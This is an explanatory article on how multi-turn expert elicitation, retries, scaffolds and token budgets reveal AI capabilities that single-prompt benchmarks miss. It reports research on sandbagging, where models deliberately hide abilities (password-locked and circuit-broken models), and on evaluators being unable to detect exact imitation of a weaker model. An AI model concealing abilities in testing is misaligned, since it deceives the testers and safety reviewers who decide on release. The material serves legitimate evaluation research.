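# Multi-turn expert elicitation and the underestimation of AI model capabilities

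## What a capability score measures and what elicitation means

Developers, governments and researchers judge what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do largely by testing it. In the most common kind of test, a program gives the model a fixed list of questions, one at a time, and marks the answers. Few people use models that way. A chemist who gets a poor answer can point out the mistake, paste in a missing document, split the problem into parts or start again the next day. So when a model fails a task at its only attempt, testers still don't know what a specialist could get from it in a week.

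### How testers arrive at a score

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a standard way of marking them, so that different models' results can be compared. A prompt is the text or image given to a model, and a prompt and its reply make one turn. Many benchmarks allow one turn per question, but others allow several. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, defines multi-turn evaluations as those that use successive queries to mirror real situations, such as a conversation with a chatbot.

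Testers can also change the model's scaffold and its inference budget. A scaffold is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. For example, the model can run code it has written and fix it. An inference budget limits the computation a model may use on one task. Testers usually count this computation in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

Testing a model under generous conditions is expensive. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of methods, from cheap single-turn questions to long, messy, real tasks in which humans may step in to clear incidental obstacles. In one such task, an AI agent, a model that acts through tools, had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost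 track of where some credentials were stored, and the run cost about $1,000. Nobody repeats such an expensive test hundreds of times, so benchmarks stay short and cheap. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the resulting scores can be too high or too low. A model may do well because its training included near copies of the test questions, or badly because it ran into a CAPTCHA or rate limit unrelated to the ability being tested.

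Even in a one-turn test, a model's score can depend on the form its answer must take. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, on 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of academic subjects. GPT-4o had scored 48% on high-school mathematics on a public leaderboard that accepts only a letter as an answer. When *ChatBench* let it reply in free text, it did well on questions from the same set.

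### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests models for risks, lists the usual methods: prompting the model to plan or divide up the task, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several candidate answers and keeping the best, using scaffolds that guide the model through revisions, and having copies of the model criticise one another's work. The institute estimates that such techniques improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training. A patient user can do some of this by hand, so hours of expert conversation with a model also count as elicitation.

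Usage of the term varies a little. NAAIMES uses "elicitation" to mean bringing out ability at whatever level the test is meant to measure, which need not be the upper bound. For example, a tester may want to know how a customer-service chatbot typically performs rather than how well it can perform at its best. NAAIMES also warns that a score may come out too high if the tester tunes prompts on the same questions that later produce the score, because the prompts will be fitted to those questions. As a rule of thumb, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and leaving the rest untouched until the end.

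The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and the best that the relevant users could get from it, so a model has a different gap for each group of people who might use it. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the field and their access to computing power. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that the European Union's code of practice for AI requires developers who sign it to use elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers.

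*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how small omissions in testing can build up into a gap between a model's score and its capability. Suppose a test set-up loses 5% of a model's performance on each of nine settings, such as tools, scaffold or prompt. The model then shows 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the performance it could have shown. If the loss is 10% per setting, it shows 39%. The calculation treats the losses as independent, which Gringras and Salahshoor call a simplification, since strength in one setting can make up for weakness in another. Their audit of the academic literature also shows that readers can seldom judge the gap for themselves. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer, only 21% disclosed whether the testers had switched reasoning on.

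### Four scores and the differences between them

Much of the disagreement over whether tests underestimate models comes from comparing scores that measure different things. Four scores matter, all on the same tasks and the same scale:

- S, the single-prompt score, is what the model scores when it gets each question once and receives no follow-up.
- A, the autonomous score, is the best score the model reaches without a human, with tools, software support and ample computation.
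- H, the unaided score, is what a person scores with ordinary resources such as the internet but no model.
- T, the team score, is what a person scores when working with the model.

S is easy to obtain, but A is harder to determine because in practice it is only the best result anyone has reached so far, and a larger budget or a better scaffold may later raise it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) notes numerous cases in which people elicited a model's latent abilities, sometimes long after its release.

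H depends on the person and on the year it is measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, points out that search engines increasingly build AI into their results, so a control group with internet access may get a model's help. Any such help raises H and makes the model look less useful than it is. Some testers try to avoid this by specifying online resources as they stood in 2023. T depends on both what the person knows and how well they use the model.

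Three differences between these scores recur in the literature. The table gives their values for a hypothetical case where S = 40, A = 55, H = 30 and T = 50, all out of 100.

| Quantity | Formula | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift: what the person gains from having the model | T − H | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Gain from interaction: how far the team exceeds the one-shot test | T − S | 50 − 40 = 10 |
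| Synergy: how far the team exceeds its better member | T − the larger of H and A | 50 − 55 = −5 |

The single-prompt score S is a lower bound on what this model can do. Anyone who knew only S would underestimate the model, since a person working with it scores ten points more. But the person adds nothing to what the model could do alone, because with good software and no human it scores 55, five points more than with the person. The elicitation gap is 15 points for users who can set up that software and 10 for users who can only chat.

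Now suppose that a specialist who scores 65 unaided works with the same model and reaches 70. The gain from interaction, T − S, rises to 30, but uplift falls to 5. Most of the 30 points come from what the specialist already knew, so a large T − S cannot by itself show that the person drew something hidden out of the model.

The literature does not use these words consistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several meanings of "uplift". Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, apply it to any increase in human performance from access to AI. The AI Security Institute uses "uplift studies" only for studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used "uplift" for changes in performance from one model version to the next. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier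 Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, defines it as the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out misuse relative to public tools alone. This definition is T − H for one population and one kind of task. Although the word suggests improvement, T − H is zero or negative in some trials.

"Synergy" has a more settled meaning. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many experiments), uses it for human-AI groups that do better than both the human alone and the AI alone. It calls improvement over the human alone "augmentation", which means the same as uplift. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, pooling 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people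 without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but scored 0.35 below whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

The shortfall also rests on just 171 comparisons, because fewer than one in ten tested the AI alone. The result of an AI-alone condition depends on how well the experimenters elicited the model's capabilities. Where they ran the model once per question, they compared the team with S instead of A, and a better-equipped model in that condition could only have lowered the synergy.

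### Three claims that need separate evidence

The statement that single-prompt tests underestimate AI models can mean any of three things:

- S understates A: with better tools, software and budgets, the model can do more by itself than the test showed.
- S understates T: a person working with the model gets further than the model did in the test.
- Experts draw more out of a model than novices do.

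Researchers can establish that A exceeds S without recruiting any participants, but this doesn't show whether people can reach the same level through conversation. People often conflate the two claims and cite a striking result from a well-equipped agent as evidence of what experts can get from a chatbot.

Only a study with people can settle whether T exceeds S, and it may not. Chang and colleagues recruited 650 online workers for their main study, gave each of them three questions to answer alone and nine to answer with a chatbot, and paid a small bonus for correct answers. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o (T) scored higher than people alone (H) but lower than GPT-4o alone when it answered in free text (S), so for these users the single-prompt score was closer to an upper bound than a lower one. This is partly because a benchmark prompt contains the whole question and all its answer options,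 whereas users introduced ambiguity. Users also sometimes caught the model's mistakes, and with the weaker Llama model, which made more of them, users' mathematics scores did not drop below the model's own. Averaged over all subjects, the two models scored 25 points apart when tested alone and less than 10 apart when people used them.

That result comes from crowdworkers with a few minutes per question, whose situation is very different from that of a specialist with a week. But it shows that adding a human does not always raise the score.

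The claim about experts is the hardest to test. A test would need novices and experts to do the same tasks with the same model, and it would need to compare their uplift rather than T, because experts would have the higher T even if the model contributed nothing. Novices start lower and have more room to gain, so the claim could well be false even if S understates T for both groups.

This matters to safety testers because a score below a threshold often serves as evidence that a model is safe to release. That evidence is weaker if the relevant users could get much more from the model than the testers did. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also matters which score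 a threshold applies to. Gupta and colleagues read most developers' frameworks as concerning help to non-experts, which T − H measures and S reflects only indirectly.

### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on the three claims:

- Theory can show under what conditions a test score must be a lower bound on ability, and where that inference breaks down.
- Experiments without human participants, in which researchers vary a model's prompts, tools, budget or training, can show how far A exceeds S.
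- Trials with novices, people without professional training in the field, can show how much access to a model changes what they achieve, because random assignment separates the model's effect from differences between the participants.
- Trials with experts can measure the same effect for professionals, while expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, can prove that an ability exists without showing how reliably other users would reach it.
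- Studies of human-AI teams can show whether people add anything to the model, provided that the researchers also test the model alone.
- Case reports and records of ordinary use can show what people obtain over weeks of real work, though without a control group nobody can tell what they would have managed anyway.

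## Why a score may be a lower bound, and when it is not

If a model completes a task without having seen the answer, it can do that task under at least those conditions. If it fails, the tester learns only that this attempt failed with this prompt, these tools and this budget. Another attempt might succeed, so the measured score is a lower bound on ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On a cybersecurity benchmark, it exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them after several, so the 5% mostly reflected the test set-up. Gringras and Salahshoor write that a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the model is really a claim about a testing configuration.

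A model can also succeed by luck. If it guesses on multiple-choice questions with four options, it will get about a quarter of them right. Lucky guesses are rarer on open-ended tasks, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that even there, one success under favourable conditions shows that a task is feasible without showing how often the model would succeed.

### When a score is too high

The lower-bound argument holds only if the answers were not in the model's training data, the grading does not pass wrong answers, and the test task resembles the real one. Each of these conditions has failed in software engineering. Many testers in that field relied on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model solves a task if its code passes a set of hidden tests.

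OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the answers had leaked. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or details of the task text word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2 recalled the software's release notes in its written reasoning, so its success is evidence of memory and shows little about skill.

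Grading errors can raise or lower a score. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required one particular implementation or checked for features missing from the description. These flaws lower the score, so it remains a lower bound, though a looser one. Tests that accept incomplete work can raise the score, so it may no longer be a lower bound. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the main fault experienced engineers found was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

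Even a fair test can measure the wrong thing. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that tests AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automated tests, often for poor code quality. On average, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automated score, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency. METR does not conclude that the models lacked the ability, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise the patch after a review. So the benchmark overstated how much usable code the models wrote at the first attempt, but may have understated what a maintainer could get by sending comments back.

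### How a user could raise performance

The simplest thing a user can do is try again. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a particular problem at each attempt, which is the success rate a single-prompt test would record. The chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, so a user who tries 50 times and can recognise a right answer will get one 92% of the time.

This calculation is valid only if 5% is the model's chance of solving that one problem. A benchmark score of 5% is an average over many problems, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that applying the formula to an average overstates the gain. If the model has a 10% chance on half the problems and none on the rest, its average is still 5%, but 50 attempts solve only about half of the problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that on each mathematics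 problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with more attempts, but the average across problems improved much more slowly because a few problems had very low success rates.

The attempts must also be independent. Attempts made in fresh sessions are nearly independent. When Bay and Yearick compared five sessions of 256 attempts per problem, the model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions. When a user keeps arguing in one long conversation, the attempts are less independent because the earlier wrong answers remain in the model's context.

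Recognising a right answer is the hardest requirement to meet. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested a small Llama model on competition mathematics. As the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when the researchers used a majority vote or a scoring model to pick one answer, the largest improvement was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick explain that voting stalls because, with more attempts, it settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, further attempts only make the vote more certain to pick it. These models were weak by today's standards, but this explanation doesn't depend on the model's strength.

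A specialist who can pick the right answer from many attempts could therefore gain a great deal, and so could a program that can do the same. For example, a proof checker can verify a mathematical proof without a human, and in that case retries raise both A, the autonomous score, and T, the team score. An expert's judgement should matter most where no automatic check exists.

Users can also catch errors before they spread. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each step right 80% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. The model alone succeeds 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. If a user checks each step, spots a share *d* of the errors and asks for one retry of each step where they spot one, each step comes out right with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × *d* × 0.8. The second term covers the cases where the model errs, the user notices and the retry works.

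| Share of errors the user spots | Success per step | Success over ten steps | Longest task with a better than even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 11% | 3 steps |
| Half | 88% | 28% | 5 steps |
| All | 96% | 66% | 16 steps |

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that a retry is at least as likely to work as the first try. But if the model lacks a fact that a step requires, the retry will fail too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic for an unaided model and also tests whether accuracy per step stays constant. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked for a running total as the words came in. Most of the models almost never missed the first addition, but their accuracy fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted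 wrong totals in the conversation history. For such models, a user who removes an error also prevents some later ones.

Past mistakes did not have this effect on reasoning models, and one of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. A user's corrections may therefore matter mainly on longer or harder tasks with newer models. If a model is 99% accurate per step, a user who spots every error raises its success rate only from 90% to nearly 100% over ten steps, but from 37% to 99% over a hundred.

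A model that looks for its own errors may not find them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models which correct their reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably improve and can get worse. In one comparison of three models, the weakest, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest, with 94% accuracy, corrected 16.7%. Perhaps the strongest model's errors were harder to correct. Either way, a high score did not mean that a model could correct its own errors, so a person or a testing tool might still help.

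Splitting up a task helps partly because it lets someone check the work after each part. *LEAD* (2026) found that models needed this splitting to perform stably on long puzzles, even when every step was easy.

Finally, a user can supply what the prompt left out. OpenAI notes that the issues behind its coding benchmarks came from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. Some of these issues, when cut down to a single prompt, omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce. A model that could ask the maintainer a question might solve a task that it fails on the benchmark.

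### How a user could lower performance

A user with perfect judgement would never do worse than the single-prompt score, because they could paste in the test question and submit the first reply. Real users don't know when to do that. They may leave out details, as the online workers in Chang and colleagues' study did, or build a false assumption into the request. OpenAI's audit found benchmark prompts that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour, and a user with a mistaken theory can easily write a similar prompt.

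Judging the answers is just as risky. In the earlier problem, where each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, suppose the user also accepts one wrong answer in twenty. Then 5% of attempts give right answers and 4.75% give wrong answers that the user accepts, so the first accepted answer is right only 51% of the time. Extra attempts cannot raise that figure. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same kind of ceiling in programming, where a limited set of tests decided which answers to accept. Many weaker models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they were given. When the researchers also penalized accepting faulty code, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

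Rejecting right answers does less damage if the user can keep trying. A user who rejects a third of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one still succeeds 82% of the time when given 50 attempts. Experts make this mistake, or at least disagree with one another about what is acceptable. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged.

In the ten-step task, where the user allows just one retry, false alarms are more harmful. If the user sends back a share *d* of the wrong steps and a share *f* of the correct ones, success per step becomes 0.8 + 0.16 × (*d* − *f*). The user helps only if they send back wrong steps at a higher rate than correct ones. Someone who sends back a quarter of the wrong steps but half of the correct ones cuts the chance of success from 11% to 6%. Even an expert could do this when the model's method is right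 but unfamiliar.

### Two ways to seek an upper bound

Anyone deciding whether to release a model wants to know the most that it could do, and a lower bound cannot tell them. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from an AI safety research group, treats elicitation as an attempt to find that maximum. It distinguishes two kinds:

- Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that human adversaries could get from a model by prompting, scaffolding or retraining it.
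- Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously a model might perform because some input in real use unlocks behaviour that it did not show in the test.

In the human-bounding kind, a red team plays the attackers. If the red team is at least as capable as the attackers, its best result should be an upper bound on theirs. The essay's example is 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors outnumber the likely terrorists, and each is probably more skilled. Whether the bound holds then depends mostly on how the two groups compare in labour and skill, including knowledge of the subject. For example, a few software engineers working for an afternoon cannot bound what a virologist might get from a model in a month.

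The bound also assumes that conditions stay fixed. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define it), anyone can keep improving scaffolds and training methods for years, and no red team can match the whole research community. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the test as methods improve. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% when somebody else built a better scaffold, which shows that an early result can be far too low to serve as an upper bound.

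The generalization-bounding kind is harder to check because the testers have to outdo the model itself. A model might underperform in a test because it has learned to avoid harmful tasks, imitates how a human would do the task, or deliberately hides an ability. Developers can prompt a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer without refusing. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of the dangerous task, then test it on similar tasks they held back.

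According to Redwood Research, fine-tuning gives a bound only if the model underperforms on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, the training penalises this, and the penalty removes the behaviour. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, but the model underperforms only on one of the other five, the training does not penalise it. The penalty can also fail if human graders cannot tell a mediocre answer from the model's best. Human examples may even teach the model a worse strategy than its own. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did, so copying humans might have made them perform worse.

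Developers can test such methods on models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide an ability, although a model that came to hide one by itself might behave differently. Both kinds of elicitation can give an upper bound, but that bound is only as reliable as the assumptions about the attackers or the model.

### Can testers show that a model lacks an ability?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers who judge models by their behaviour have no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might also learn the missing parts from material it reads while working.

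*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) makes the argument mathematically, describing the model and its evaluator by which inputs each can tell apart. If the model misses a distinction that the evaluator sees, it must give the same reply to two different inputs, and an evaluator who tries both will notice. If the model sees every distinction the evaluator sees and more, it can answer as though it saw only what the evaluator sees. A pass therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can distinguish, but no upper bound. Pushing the model harder doesn't help if it keeps imitating a weaker model. A sharper evaluator might catch an imperfect imitation, but no evaluator who sees only behaviour can detect an exact one. Mahran concludes that a safety argument based on behaviour alone has to assume that the model is cooperating.

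This proves that concealment is possible but does not show that it is likely. The theory also assumes that the model can work out the concealing replies, which may itself be difficult.

People who claim that a model lacks an ability generally offer evidence instead of proof. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes what such a claim should contain. A red team as resourceful as the likely users identifies ways to cause harm and designs test tasks that a model would have to master before it could cause that harm. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, that fine-tuning reliably brings out abilities of this kind, and that the model will not acquire them while in use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) held that developers could already make reasonable arguments of this kind, though it expected models to eventually become too capable for them.

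The essay from Redwood Research gives a reason to think large hidden abilities would be hard to miss. If a model underperforms on many tasks, training has many chances to remove the habit, and a few examples may be enough, as they are for removing refusals. If it underperforms on only a few tasks, those failures may stand out because the model can do harder tasks. The essay acknowledges that this is less reassuring for skills whose normal level nobody can predict.

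The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because evidence can make a hidden ability unlikely without ruling it out. Suppose testers initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has a large hidden ability, and their methods would reveal such an ability 90% of the time. If they find nothing, their estimate should fall to about 2%. If the methods work only half the time, it should fall to 11%. So the disagreement is largely about how often elicitation works, and there is little evidence about that for abilities beyond any human's. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers cannot train a model on examples of attacks that nobody has discovered.

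Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept that the problem is easier to solve for misuse by people, since evaluators need only consider what humans can elicit. In principle, testers who are better at elicitation than the likely attackers could assess that risk. But Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations fell short of this, and they doubted that evaluators could match a state with large resources. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their scores as lower bounds and report the conditions under which they were elicited, and that independent testers get the resources to try what the developer could not.

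## Experiments without human participants

Researchers can measure how loose a lower bound is by testing the same model again under better conditions. Most of these experiments compare the autonomous score (A) with the single-prompt score (S) or with an earlier estimate of A made on a smaller budget. Others put a second model in the user's place, which comes closer to measuring the team score (T).

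### Better tools and larger budgets

The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks its researchers to set a baseline before they try to improve a model's performance, and to report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked. A technique that helps with one model or task often does little for another.

An early study by METR, in 2024, found modest gains. METR wanted to know how much testers should allow for improvements that someone might add to a model after its test. It assembled 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or building a small web service, and gave them to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task. The simplest scaffold only let the model run commands and Python code, and later ones added file editing, web browsing and tools for structured reasoning. In the most elaborate one, the model proposed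 eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one.

With METR's simplest scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR's tools and prompts raised this to 38%, a difference small enough to be chance. Only the second comparison uses the same model throughout, because OpenAI's training changed the model in the first. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to get dramatically more out of a model that has already had competent training as an agent. It said 8 points might be too low, partly because it could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public interface and left out some obvious techniques. Extra software can also lower a score. With the same model, two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse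 than METR's simplest scaffold.

METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but newer models keep improving for much longer, at least in cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's software condensed the earlier parts of the record so that the model could keep working within its memory limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older ones gained less. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of the tasks.

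Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. A single run at the full limit still cost only about $10 on average, and always less than $60. Testing gets expensive because testers repeat such runs over many tasks, which an attacker with one target doesn't have to do. Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

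AISI also expresses ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates these horizons with only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep old and new models comparable, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published two months later, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite was 12 hours as of May.

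Longer tasks need more tokens. According to AISI, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and can need billions for a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones safety testers care about. One of AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

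A better model can matter more than a better test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title solved it in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, so even a perfect test of that model would have revealed little about its successors.

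### Where extra attempts and feedback help

Large budgets may be unusually helpful in cybersecurity, because an agent can run an attack and see whether it worked. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared cybersecurity with other fields. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same simple scaffold on five public benchmarks, raised the token limits, and let each model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The benchmarks were SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions), TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and HealthBench (medical conversations, marked against physicians' criteria).

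| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Extended limit | Points gained from the larger limit | Points gained from submitting again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

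The last two columns overlap, so they should not be added. The gains from a larger limit varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

A tester who starts from a smaller budget will find a larger gap. *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, whereas the table shows about one point or less. These results are compatible because the table starts from the most generous limits in common use, which already capture most of the gain. Readers often can't tell which case applies to a published result, since 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit.

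On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a larger token budget didn't help. Submitting again did help, with about 90% of the gain coming within three submissions. On cyber tasks, by contrast, all ten models in AISI's data were still improving at 50 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues also varied the response the model received after each submission. In one condition, the response confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In the other, it showed whether the answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, models got about 24% of the questions right with their first submission. Resubmitting raised this to about 33% without feedback on correctness and about 50% with it. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, though much less, and made no clear difference on the other three benchmarks.

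This feedback is the experiment's closest approximation to a user who corrects the model. The software was more reliable than any expert because it never misjudged an answer, but it didn't explain mistakes or suggest other approaches, as an expert would. A person who can instantly mark an answer to an expert-level question may also already know the answer, in which case the model gives them little uplift. McFadyen and colleagues consider this kind of feedback most realistic when the answer can be checked outside the model, such as by running code or verifying a formal proof.

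The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even one that the model later replaced. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They did not change on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a right answer kept it. So on some tasks, only a user who can pick out the better answer gets the full measured gain, as in the retry calculation earlier. In a small pilot, another model could do much of this selection on some benchmarks.

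Starting afresh helped most on questions that required no tools. When the researchers split one large budget into ten separate attempts, the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one right answer rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and for three of the newer models it fell. Newer models generally gained less from fresh starts because they made better use of one long attempt. On a hard task that a newer model can do alone, a patient user may get better results by leaving it running than by restarting it repeatedly.

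McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound because they used one simple scaffold throughout. A curve that levels off may reflect the model's limit or only the scaffold's.

### Models with a hidden ability

Researchers need a model whose true ability they already know to tell whether a low score reflects a real limit or a poor elicitation method. Some create one by hiding an ability behind a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained the password. Testers can measure a model's true ability with the password, then remove it and see how much of that ability each method recovers.

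When the researchers fine-tuned a locked model on a small number of good worked examples, it usually regained the ability, even if the examples came from a narrower field than the test. Testers who had no examples but could judge the model's answers could use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers. This often worked too, but less reliably.

Password locks may be too easy to break, so Hofstätter and colleagues built a more stubborn version. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains how researchers make the two types:

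- To make a password-locked model, they fine-tune it to answer correctly when the password is present and incorrectly when it is absent.
- To make a circuit-broken model, they take a password-locked one and also train its internal activity to differ when the password is absent. The lock then affects how the model processes the question as well as the words it produces.

Hofstätter and colleagues tried changing the prompts for both types of model, steering the models by altering their internal activity as they ran, and fine-tuning them. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both types, but steering failed. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques also seemed to help.

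The difference may arise because a multiple-choice question shows the model the right answer among the options. A model that reliably avoided the right option out of four would score below the 25% expected from guessing, which would suggest that it could recognise the answer. Coding tasks offer no such clue, because a model hiding its skill and a model without any both write programs that fail.

Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it. A tester facing an ordinary model doesn't know how hard its abilities are to bring out, so it makes sense to use the method that also worked in the hardest case. But someone using a chatbot usually can't fine-tune the model behind it. If no prompt brings out an ability, a specialist may fail to reach it in conversation however well they know their field, while the developer or someone who stole the model's weights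 could reach it quickly by fine-tuning.

Testers who can't fine-tune a model have other options. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* uses prefilling, in which the tester writes the opening of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Prefilling requires no training or examples, and it recovered part of the hidden ability.

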